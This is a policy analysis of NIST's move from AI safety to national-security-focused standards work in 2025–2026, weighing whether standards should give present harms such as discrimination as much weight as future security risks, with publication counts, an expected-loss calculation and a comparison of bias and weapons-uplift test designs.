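An anonymous researcher at a member organization told Wired that the administration no longer valued "safety, fairness, misinformation, and responsibility", and predicted that discriminatory algorithms would go unchecked. Genevieve Smith (2025) called the change short-sighted and noted that the earlier agreement had encouraged members to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs. Stella Biderman, who heads the nonprofit EleutherAI, another member, thought the changes came more or less directly from the White House and was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist".

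Wired could not establish whether anyone at the White House had taken part, or whether the new wording would affect what most researchers did. Outsiders still can't tell, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### From safety to standards and innovation

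In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's statement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is a doubtful description of NIST, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone. He could more fairly have argued that voluntary guidance can become a burden once legislatures and customers demand it, as Colorado's legislature had planned to do with the AI RMF. But that argument also applies to security guidance, and Lutnick kept the security work.

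The mission became narrower as well as friendlier to business. In 2023 the institute's job was to evaluate "risks and impacts" in general, but since June 2025 its risk evaluations have been limited to national security. Oduro objected that the Center had become industry's contact point in government, while the institute's mission had also included academia and civil society. She saw it "cleaving off values altogether" in favor of innovation. She also doubted that the Center would keep cooperating with other countries' institutes, but so far it has, hosting their network and testing Kimi K3 with the British institute.

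In July 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a trade group that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and made it run "x-risk evals", meaning tests for dangers to humanity's survival, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to return to writing standards and measurement science, after which industry could run whatever evaluations it liked.

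Kratsios's position is consistent with NIST's history. For example, the agency sells a reference powder for cholesterol tests and leaves the testing of patients to others. But the Center has continued to test models, and the White House itself asked for more evaluations the day before he spoke.

### The AI Action Plan

That request was in the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which has more than 90 recommendations. The March 2026 briefing by NIST quotes those that the agency was working on, and they go well beyond the deletions that attracted most attention:

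- On security, NIST should build and maintain evaluations related to national security, and help create standards for high-security AI data centers.
- On Chinese models, it should test for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points, and publish the results as appropriate.
- On adoption, it should work with fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture on national standards, and measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks.
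- On measurement, it should develop the science of evaluating models, publish guidelines for agencies that want to run their own tests, and hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.
- On deepfakes, it should consider turning an existing evaluation program into a guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark.
- On the AI RMF, it should remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

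The White House did not ignore present harms altogether, since deepfakes are already used for fraud and abuse. The request about Chinese models shows what "ideological bias" has meant in practice. The political slant the Center has publicly reported is DeepSeek's repetition of Chinese government narratives, and its briefing mentions no equivalent test of American models.

The White House placed the deletions from the AI RMF in a part of the plan about free speech. It argued that government policy should not interfere with free expression or promote what it called social engineering. A defender could add that a measurement laboratory has no special authority to decide which statements are misinformation, and that companies might suppress lawful opinions to follow its framework. A critic could reply that some falsehoods are not matters of opinion. If someone clones a mayor's voice to tell voters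 the wrong election date, the harm is the same whether or not NIST's framework mentions misinformation.

Congress had not told NIST to define any of these three subjects, so the White House could ask NIST to remove them without contradicting the statute. The White House did not ask NIST to delete fairness or bias, which the statute requires the framework to define.

### The consortium's new purpose

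In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Its stated purpose has become shorter with each version. In 2023, members were to help find measurement methods that promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the May notice, NIST (2026) referred only to "the development and use of AI". By October 20, when NIST last updated its invitation to new members, the aim was to promote "the development of super intelligence (SI)".

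In 2023 NIST said it was expanding its measurement work to manage AI's risks, protect "the public and our planet", reduce uncertainty in markets and encourage extraordinary innovations. In the 2026 announcement Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, used nearly the same sentence but kept only the last of these four goals, the one about innovations.

The list of expertise also changed between the founding notice and the October 2026 invitation:

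| Areas of expertise | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Only in 2023 | 7 | Safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; red-teaming; human-AI teaming; socio-technical methods; fairness |
| In both | 10 | Data; metrology; governance; design; deployment; testing methods; explainability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |
| Only in 2026 | 1 | Security vulnerabilities |

The October invitation contains neither "ideological bias", the phrase that caused the dispute in 2025, nor the three terms that NIST replaced with it.

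The new task groups show the work better than the list does. According to NIST, four of the six cover general methods: a draft standard for testing, templates for documentation, gaps in evaluation science, and the labeling of results for ARIA. A fifth revives the earlier consortium's group on chemical and biological security. The sixth, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), is a project with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks. Its name is misleading for anyone looking for work on discrimination, because the project is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

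The group on chemical and biological security returned after the term "AI safety" was removed from the documents, but no group on fairness did. Some other subjects have returned. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists the areas of work in the May notice, including privacy engineering, monitoring systems after deployment, and authenticating digital content, which NIST had cut from the agreement in 2025.

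### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He argued that the old name undersells today's leading systems, which "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order cites only one consultation, a poll of Trump's social media followers. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence".

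The order does not change what the law covers. "Super intelligence" means what the U.S. Code already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Earlier regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. Kratsios had 60 days to propose a new definition, but the statute would change only if Congress passed it.

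The order brought the Center's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its six tasks hardly changed. NIST now uses both "AI" and "super intelligence", since the AI RMF kept its name.

The mixture could confuse people who use NIST's work. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Under the order, the word also covers a simple program that scores tenants. A landlord who sees a NIST guideline on "SI systems" may not realize that it applies to him. The law firm Wiley warns in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. The terms already differ in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".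 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that federal officials had mostly complied but that several departments still used both terms.

### A count of publications

An agency can change its stated mission without changing its work, so NIST's publications are also worth checking. The count below covers 24 documents that NIST issued between January 2025 and early December 2026. It starts from the outputs in the March 2026 briefing and adds other guidance, methods and results that NIST has posted. It includes drafts, outlines and research posts with new results, but excludes announcements, requests for comment without a draft, and documents published by other bodies. Successive versions of one document count once, as do updates to one set of results.

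Each document is classified by the kind of risk it mainly addresses. The security category covers attacks on AI systems, attacks and weapons that AI could help with, and assessments of Chinese models. The present harms category covers errors, bad advice and unequal treatment that affect a system's users or the people it is used to judge. The third category covers methods that could be used for any risk.

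| Kind of risk | The Center | Rest of NIST, mainly the Laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Errors and unequal treatment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Any risk | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| All | 13 | 11 | 24 |

Five of the Center's nine security documents assess Chinese models: DeepSeek's 2025 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3. The other four are the draft on misuse, the agent hijacking experiments, the practices for incidents during training, and the November draft on uplift. The Center's four general documents are AI 800-2, AI 800-3, AI 800-4, and its study of cheating.

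The security documents from the rest of NIST are the Cyber AI Profile, an outline of security controls for AI, and the new classification of attacks. The general documents are the two zero drafts, the TEVV-Athlon draft, the road map for tests on unpublished data, and the concept note on critical infrastructure. The three on errors and unequal treatment are the report on the ARIA pilot, the ARIA manual, and the face recognition results for demographic groups. Of all 24 documents, only the face recognition results mainly measure differences between groups of people, and none deals mainly with discrimination in hiring, lending or housing.

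A few placements are debatable. The concept note could go under security, because it concerns power and water systems, and AI 800-4 could go under errors, because monitoring a system in use is a way to find them. With both changes, the totals would be 13 for security, 4 for errors and unequal treatment, and 7 for any risk.

The count shows only a balance, and measuring a shift would require sorting the publications of 2023 and 2024 in the same way. Two of the Center's security documents, the draft on misuse and the hijacking experiments, date from January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The count also gives a short outline as much weight as a study of 19 benchmarks, and it may have missed documents. General methods are also hard to sort because they can help with any kind of harm. For example, an evaluator could use the method for calculating margins of error in AI 800-3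 as easily in a test of racial bias as in a test of hacking.

The table's larger gap is unpublished work. Most of the Center's evaluations never become public, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that the Center had stopped publishing its research, though the Center released the uplift draft about two weeks later. The table therefore probably understates how much of NIST's effort goes into security.

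None of the Center's documents dealt with errors or unequal treatment, because of its national security mission. The Laboratory's figure is more informative, because the Laboratory is now mainly responsible for work on bias. Of the 11 documents from outside the Center, 3 dealt with errors or unequal treatment and 3 with security.

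## Should standards give present harms as much weight as future security risks?

The publication count shows how many documents NIST has produced on each kind of risk. People who want more weight for present harms may instead want NIST to spend more staff time and money on those harms, mention them in its standards, or make the standards stricter about them. An argument for one of these requests may give little support to another.

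### Three meanings of weight

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups made three requests in their March 2026 comment on AI 800-2. They asked NIST and the Center to put resources into public benchmarks for seven fields, including housing, health care and criminal justice. They also asked NIST to name disparate treatment and disparate impact in its practice on defining an evaluation's objective. Finally, they asked NIST to class discriminatory output as worst-case behavior. Evaluators would then have to test for it in any system whose use falls under civil rights law before they could claim to follow the guideline.

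If NIST spent the same amount testing for present harms and future security risks, it could test for discrimination in dozens of settings and for help with a weapon in perhaps one. An evaluator can run 1,000 pairs of loan applications through a language model in about a day, while an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do a task, may need hundreds of volunteers and months of work.

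Mentioning a harm in its documents takes NIST very little effort, and it can matter a lot because laws such as the Texas act refer to what NIST has written. But a document can mention a harm without being strict about it. The Generative AI Profile, for example, lists harmful bias but does not tie it to the advice on halting a dangerous system.

### The letter from 21 organizations

*Ensuring “AI safety” into the future begins with how we address algorithmic harms now* is a letter that 21 organizations sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on March 18, 2024. The signatories included the research institute Data & Society, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports, Mozilla and several labor groups. According to Data & Society, the signatories were responding to people in industry and government who had focused on "existential" risks, or threats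 to humanity's survival. They made four claims in support of addressing present harms.

One argument is that present harms are well evidenced. The signatories cite an investigation of insurers that used algorithms to cut off older patients' care, and a false face recognition match that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. They also cite work on jobs, water use and military targeting. These examples show that AI systems harm people, but they are much weaker evidence of how many. For example, the signatories' claim about biased medical treatment relies on Omiye and colleagues, who put nine questions to four language models in 2023. All four models sometimes repeated discredited beliefs about race and the body. That is a good reason to worry about doctors who use such models, but Omiye's team did not study any patients.

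The signatories contrast this with the evidence on existential risks, which they call "in many ways speculative". In support, they cite a letter that House Science Committee leaders from both parties sent to NIST's director on December 14, 2023. NIST was planning to fund outside research on AI safety, and the House members doubted the quality of the field. They described its findings as "often self-referential" and complained that researchers had not revised them after criticism from subject experts. They added that some researchers used discredited evaluation methods or skipped peer review.

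Poor research leaves the size of a risk unknown. If a careless report predicts that a bridge will collapse, the town should order a better inspection, because the bridge may still be unsafe. The House members likewise wanted NIST to demand better science and did not ask it to abandon the subject. Their criticism was also broader than the March letter suggests. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024), submitted six weeks before that letter, cites their view that AI safety tools and methods in general lack scientific validity. That criticism also applies to weak tests for bias.

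The 21 organizations' claim is also limited to "existential" risk, so a reader can accept it and still want NIST to do a great deal of security testing. Human extinction is far more speculative than a model helping a criminal break into a hospital's network, and most of the Center's published tests concern hacking. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) dismisses existential risk as "speculative and distracting" but counts AI help with weapons, disinformation and hacking as real risks. It calls for a permanent government body to test for them and cites NIST's face recognition tests as the example to follow.

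### Do methods carry over?

The letter's third claim gives people who fear future risks a reason to care about present harms. The signatories call methods for measuring and preventing today's harms "evergreen". These methods include testing before deployment, explainability, impact assessment, continued measurement and repair of harm, and the signatories expect them to help with new threats such as an AI system that hijacks critical infrastructure. In its earlier comment, Data & Society gave examples of documents that already exist for other kinds of AI. A model card records how a developer built a model and what it is for. A risk card records specific ways in which a language model could cause harm, with sample inputs and outputs.

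NIST's work supports part of this claim. The formulas for margins of error in AI 800-3 work equally well for a test of racial bias and a test of hacking. An uplift trial has the same design as a trial in which nurses answer questions about medicines with or without AI. Both require researchers to study people using a system, which is the sociotechnical approach the signatories want. The signatories apply this approach to security as well, arguing that human behavior and institutional habits can matter as much to cybersecurity as technical flaws. For example, testing the model alone would not reveal that an employee approves every request from an AI agent without reading it.

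Other parts of the work on present harms do not carry over to security risks. An expert on lending discrimination cannot judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct, and a laboratory that tests hiring programs doesn't need protection against foreign spies. Repairing harm is the weakest item on the list, because an agency can restore a benefit it wrongly cut off but cannot bring back the victims of an epidemic. If methods really are evergreen, NIST could also develop them on security problems first and lend them to civil rights testers later. The signatories would therefore need a further reason to put present harms first, such as the larger supply of real cases on which to check a method. Researchers can compare a bias test's results with what happened to actual applicants, but they have almost no real outcomes against which to check a test for weapons help.

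### What the signatories asked for

Finally, they argued that attention to new risks "should not come at the expense of" work on existing ones. They knew NIST faced budget cuts and accepted that it might have to make hard choices, but did not say which work it should drop if it could not afford everything. Whether the two kinds of work compete is a separate question.

The March 2024 letter's signatories wanted the institute that became the Center to deal with ordinary automated decision systems as well as advanced models, and they wanted NIST to hire enough people for all its duties. They thought future risks deserved "some attention" but did not ask for present and future harms to get equal weight. Their summary was that addressing theoretical risks "begins with" the ways AI is harming people now, which suggests that they might have given present harms more weight than future ones.

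Six months later, critics of a narrow agenda could put similar requests to the institute's leaders in person. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarizes a meeting on September 13, 2024, with participants from NFHA, Data & Society, RAND, Princeton and other organizations. They agreed that security risks could have far-reaching effects but wanted the institute to cover "a spectrum of risks and harms", including harm from current uses. They recommended three practical steps:

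- evaluate models together with the settings in which people use them, since one participant observed that safety is not a property of a model;
- bring in social scientists, including anthropologists and linguists, who could notice failures in languages that most testers don't speak;
- create templates for reporting harms and pool the reports in a database that independent researchers could analyze.

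The last of these would improve the evidence on how common present harms are, which is thin in the March letter. Some participants also argued that biases in language models could create greater risks over time if nobody addressed them. The meeting's rules barred attributing remarks, so the summary cannot show how strongly each organization held these views.

### The case for putting security first

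Whitaker (2024), in *A Playbook for AI Policy*, a Manhattan Institute report, argues for an especially limited government role, focused on national security and chiefly on frontier models and military systems. He would leave most "narrow" AI alone, including cancer detection and face recognition. He thinks existing rules could cover medical, financial and legal advice where necessary, and that a hands-off approach gives companies more room to experiment. He makes exceptions for some present harms, including "acute issues" such as deepfake fraud, and would ban nonconsensual deepfake pornography.

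Whitaker says AI has been part of many technologies, such as phone cameras and typing, for years "without consequence". This is fair for autocorrect but not for face recognition, which wrongly flagged Rite Aid customers as shoplifters. His argument is also mainly against regulation. NIST could measure the error rates of a tenant-screening program without regulating anyone, so someone who shares his dislike of regulation might still want the measurement.

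The possible size of the loss is a stronger reason to put security first. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers 2025), a report for the security think tank CNAS, warns about automated cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. It adds that, beyond harming its victims, one AI disaster could turn the public against a useful technology. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but after it and the Chernobyl disaster, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. This reasoning gives some support to weighting present harms equally, because a series of scandals over wrongful arrests or lost benefits could also destroy public trust.

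Defenses also take time to build, so Egan and colleagues argue that a wait-and-see approach would be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks. Experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. Most virologists in a survey that Egan and colleagues cite expected no AI model to beat a top team on a written test of laboratory problems until after 2030, but a model matched such teams in 2025. The trial with 153 novices showed that a high score on that test did not mean novices could do the laboratory work, but the early result left governments less time to find out whether they could.

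Two memos from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) address when to prepare for future risks. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, written before President Trump returned to office, acknowledged that the models of the day raised no immediate concern, but proposed a warning system to give defenders time to respond before a new capability became public. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from mid-2025, proposes a larger version of the Center with a laboratory secure enough to protect copies of models from theft, and estimates that reaching full capacity would take more than 18 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months, so an agency that started building only after a closed model became dangerous might finish about a year after anyone could download an equally capable one.

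Another argument is that companies understand their models, but only the government has certain information about nuclear weapons, biological threats and foreign hackers. Egan and colleagues cite Anthropic's work with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which began in early 2024, to test its models for nuclear risks. A university could run a good test of racial bias in lending, but it could not replace that agency. This is a sound reason for the government to test for weapons risks, but a weaker one for NIST to do it, because most of the secrets belong to other agencies. Egan and colleagues would answer that someone has to combine those agencies' knowledge with skill in evaluating AI, and they want the Center to lead that work.

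### Who else would deal with discrimination?

Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, defended a narrow remit for the country's AI institute when he explained to a parliamentary committee why it would stop working on bias. He wrote that his department already handled bias through a program called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. The institute could then concentrate on the most serious risks, including danger that might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

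Specialization of this kind can work, provided that somebody else handles what the specialists leave out. American courts and agencies were handling discrimination long before NIST took up AI, and the 21 organizations described NIST's work as complementing theirs. A supporter of the Center's present mission could therefore argue that the Center should study weapons, the Information Technology Laboratory should study bias, and civil rights agencies should punish those who break the law.

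But enforcement agencies need test methods, and they seldom have a measurement laboratory. If a rejected tenant complains about a screening program, an investigator has to know what test would show discrimination and how large a sample it needs. Kyle was able to name a program that would continue the work his institute gave up, whereas NIST has published little on discrimination outside face recognition. American protections against discrimination have also weakened, since the president has told agencies to make disparate-impact claims a low priority and Colorado has repealed its duty of care. The argument for leaving discrimination to other agencies could also remove security work from NIST, because the Energy Department and the National Security Agency already deal with nuclear weapons and hacking.

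Because Kyle's remit includes crime, whether his institute studies a harm can depend more on its cause than on whether it is happening now or might happen later. If criminals used AI to steal $2,000 from each of 100,000 people, the institute could study the problem. If a badly designed program wrongly denied the same people $2,000 each in benefits, the problem would fall outside the institute's focus. Oduro objects that governments now choose which harms to address by whether they threaten the state, which excludes bias and discrimination no matter how thoroughly researchers have documented them.

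People worried about advanced AI also object to an exclusive focus on misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compares it to worrying about an airplane's pilot while ignoring the airplane. A model that runs a power grid could fail disastrously without any attacker. Kyle's remit leaves room for work on such failures, but the American Center's published tests have mostly concerned how people could misuse or attack a model.

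### An expected-loss comparison

The argument about size seems to invite a calculation. The AI RMF defines risk as a function of probability and consequences, so suppose an agency multiplies them. In an invented example, AI systems wrongly cost 100,000 people $2,000 each every year. The loss is certain and comes to

100,000 × $2,000 = $200 million a year

A disaster that has never happened would cost $100 billion. Its expected loss equals that of the present harm if its yearly probability is

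$200 million / $100 billion = 0.2%

or one chance in 500. Suppose that informed people put the probability anywhere from 0.01% to 2%:

| Yearly probability of the disaster | Expected yearly loss | Compared with the present harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | one-twentieth |
| 0.2% | $200 million | equal |
| 2% | $2 billion | ten times |

Either harm could greatly outweigh the other. The agency can improve its estimate of the present harm by examining case files, and would probably get within a factor of two. If the true figure were $100 million or $400 million, the break-even probability would move only to 0.1% or 0.4%. Estimates of the disaster's probability vary by a factor of 200, and the agency has no case files it can use to narrow that range.

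Waiting doesn't help much either. If the yearly probability of a disaster were constant, the agency would need about 1,500 years without one to rule out a probability of 0.2% at 95% confidence from the record alone. Ten years without a disaster would be compatible with a yearly probability of more than 20%. AI also changes so quickly that last year's probability may be a poor guide to next year's. Egan and colleagues themselves write of "significant uncertainty" about the worst scenarios, and the FAS memo on an enlarged Center calls the risk from current models very uncertain.

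### What the calculation omits

Comparing harms only in dollars leaves out people's rights. Suppose a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their race saves employers $300 million a year and costs the applicants $200 million. The net gain is $100 million, but American law forbids this discrimination even when it produces a net gain. Many people would also object to a program that denies benefits without a hearing, even if its gains exceeded its losses. People who would give security risks priority can answer that everyone also has a right not to be killed in an epidemic, and that a developer who releases a dangerous model exposes people to that risk without their consent.

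Who loses the money also matters. A $2,000 loss is a tenth of a year's income for a family with an income of $20,000, but a hundredth for a family with $200,000. If the agency counted each dollar lost by poor families three times, the present harm would count as $600 million and the break-even probability would rise to 0.6%. Present harms often fall repeatedly on the same groups, so a person could lose an apartment, a loan and a job to similar errors. But a disaster might also hit poor people hardest, as many epidemics have, and then the same adjustment would apply to both sides of the comparison.

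Some losses are final. The government could repay everyone who lost $2,000, with interest, but an epidemic's dead would stay dead. The $100 billion figure may also hide a much worse possibility. Suppose that, if the disaster happened, there would be a 1% chance of its costing $10 trillion instead. The average cost would then rise to

0.99 × $100 billion + 0.01 × $10 trillion = $199 billion

and the break-even probability would fall by half, to about 0.1%. An outcome that almost never occurs would account for half the expected cost. That is a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but it also makes the calculation easy to manipulate, because anyone can win the argument by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Some present harms are irreversible as well. Nobody can give back a night in a cell or revive a patient whose insurer cut off necessary care.

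The most important omission for NIST is how much a standard would reduce each harm. A town should not spend its whole safety budget on earthquakes merely because they are the largest danger, if it can do little about them and could prevent many deaths by repairing traffic lights. Suppose a fairness standard prevented 10% of the present harm, saving $20 million a year. To save as much, a security standard would have to achieve the following:

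| Yearly probability of the disaster | Reduction needed to save $20 million a year |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | impossible, since removing the whole risk saves $10 million |
| 0.2% | 10% |
| 2% | 1% |

Nobody has good figures for how much standards would reduce either present harms or future security risks, and careless companies can ignore either kind of standard. Researchers could at least count wrongly rejected applicants before and after companies adopted a fairness standard.

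The calculation does give NIST one reason to study a risk whose probability nobody knows. Suppose the disaster's yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, and a program costing $100 million a year would halve it. Without more information, the program looks worthwhile, with an average net benefit of about $402 million a year. If a test could reveal the true probability, the government could skip the program when the risk was low, and the average net benefit would rise to $450 million. The government could therefore pay up to about $48 million a year for that test. Real evaluations reveal only part of the answer, because they can show whether a model has a dangerous ability, but not how many people would try to use it or whether the police would stop them.

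### The best reply on each side

Those who put security first can reply that present harms have more evidence behind them partly because nobody prevented them, and that an agency that waits for the same quality of evidence about an epidemic will always act too late. It can instead measure capabilities, which exist before anyone uses them to do damage. Even a critical article, Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Security*, describes the security approach as "measurable, but potentially narrow". The Center has shown that testers can measure how far a model gets through a simulated attack, so security work is no longer entirely speculative. However, predicting actual deaths from a test score is still largely guesswork.

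Defenders of present harms can reply that a large enough guess about future harm will outweigh any number of documented victims, so people who already suffer from AI systems would never get priority. Those people cannot rely on the market either. Egan and colleagues say that commercial incentives are insufficient for national security because a company does not bear most of the damage its model could do. The same is true of a vendor whose program wrongly rejects a tenant, since the tenant is not its customer. If weak incentives justify public testing for security risks, they also help justify it for present harms.

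The strength of these replies depends on whether the issue is funding, the text of the standards, or their strictness. Funding is better decided by what the next million dollars would accomplish than by estimates of total losses, which can't settle the question for either side. Paired tests for discrimination are inexpensive and have a good claim to some of that money, even if security keeps the larger share. Equal treatment in the text is easier to defend, because naming one harm takes little away from the others and legislators may copy what NIST writes. A security advocate could object that long lists distract readers from the worst dangers, but NIST can mark those dangers and still list the others.

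How strict a standard is should depend on what happens if a test misses something. When a single failure could kill thousands, it makes sense to require testing before release and to hold the model back if the result is bad. When a lender can detect a mistake and compensate the applicant, the standard can rely more on monitoring after launch, though someone has to look for the mistakes. This rule would not always favor future risks. A triage model that misses heart attacks can cause irreversible harm now, and its patients have as good a claim to a strict test before launch as the possible victims of a weapon.

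## Are present harms and future risks separate problems that compete for attention?

People who want NIST to give present harms more weight often rely on two testable claims. One is that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from the people AI is harming now. The other is that methods developed for present harms will also work on new threats. Both claims assume that present and future risks are easy to tell apart, but this became harder in 2026.

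### What warnings about catastrophe do to public concern

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

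If warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms, someone who has just read about human extinction should worry less about bias than someone who hasn't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate problems, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be consistent across topics.

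Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines on ratings of *immediate* risks. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually call a result significant if this value is below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate risks | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
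|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The only result that suggests distraction is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants did take in the headlines, which raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group in the June experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

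These experiments are good evidence about the effect of reading five headlines once, but they can't show what years of news coverage do. So far, only Hoes and Gilardi themselves appear to have repeated the tests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least. That fits the finding that immediate harms worry people more, though it doesn't show whether one worry displaces another.

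*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts were far from a consensus. The question also forced a trade-off that Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales did not, because an expert who picked weapons had only two choices left. That is closer to the choice an agency faces when it divides a limited budget.

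### Public concern and staff time

A person can start worrying about weapons without worrying any less about bias. But if a laboratory moves four of its twelve AI testers to hacking tests, only eight are left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

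The clearest example of one kind of work displacing the other within an institution is Britain's AI institute, which gave up work on bias to concentrate on the most serious risks. The American evidence is harder to interpret. NIST removed fairness from its consortium agreement and kept security, but the Trump administration objected to some of the fairness work on political grounds and might have cut it even if nobody had been worried about weapons.

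Concern about advanced AI can also bring in money and people that benefit other work. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this general argument. NIST set up the Center largely because of concern about advanced models, and the Center's staff helped develop statistical methods that a civil rights group could use. A few months after setting up the Center, NIST also started ARIA, its program for testing AI applications with ordinary users.

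To find out whether security work crowds out other work, researchers would need records of staff hours by subject; a count of publications wouldn't be enough. Suppose that hours spent on security rose from 100 a week to 300 while hours spent on discrimination stayed at 50. Discrimination's share would fall from a third to a seventh without any reduction in the work on it. Someone who wants equal weight would object to the smaller share, while someone who wants a working test of lending programs would care more about whether 50 hours are enough.

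### A bias test and a weapons test compared

The easiest way to judge the claim that methods carry over between present harms and future risks is to compare two tests step by step. One checks whether a hiring program treats applicants differently because of race, and the other checks whether a language model helps novices make a biological weapon.

| Step | Bias in a hiring program | Help with a biological weapon |
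|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The program's own decision to recommend an interview | Success at a harmless task that needs similar skills |
| Sample | Résumés and job advertisements | People who resemble the likely attackers |
| Comparison | The same résumé under another name | Other novices, who have only the internet |
| Access | The product as employers use it | A version with reduced safeguards |
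| Publication | Data, code and results | Results and general design, without sensitive details |

Both teams need to define an outcome in advance, make a comparison that isolates one cause, and calculate a margin of error. A statistician could move between the teams and use most of the same skills.

The bias team has an advantage that the weapons team can't copy, because it can compare each résumé with itself. Suppose it runs 1,000 résumés through the program twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. For 45 résumés the program recommends an interview only under the white name, and for 15 only under the Black name. It treats the other 940 the same both times. The gap is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of

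1.96 × √(60 − 30² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.5 points

So the team can be fairly confident that the name matters. If it had used a different set of 1,000 résumés for each group, with interview rates near 50%, the margin of error would have been about 4.4 points, and the same gap could easily have been due to chance.

The cheapest and most precise way to test for bias, which is to compare the same subject under two conditions, can't measure how much a model helps a person. A novice who has done a laboratory task with an AI system has learned from it, so a second attempt without AI wouldn't be a fair comparison. Researchers have to compare different people instead, and if about half succeeded, they would need roughly 8,500 people in each group to get a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points.

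The teams also need different kinds of access. The bias team should test the product with its settings unchanged, since it wants to know how the product treats real applicants. The weapons team needs a version with reduced safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. The bias team can publish nearly everything, so that applicants, lawyers and rival vendors can check its work, but the weapons team may have to withhold the details that would most help others check its own.

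Some lessons from security also apply to present harms. Scimex (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, as saying that testers must examine the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because danger can build up over several steps. A recruiting agent, for example, might write a fair job ad, search for candidates on a site that few older people use, and then rank everyone it found without bias. A test of the ranking alone would miss the problem with the search. Testers could use the same kind of activity log to look for a break-in or for discrimination.

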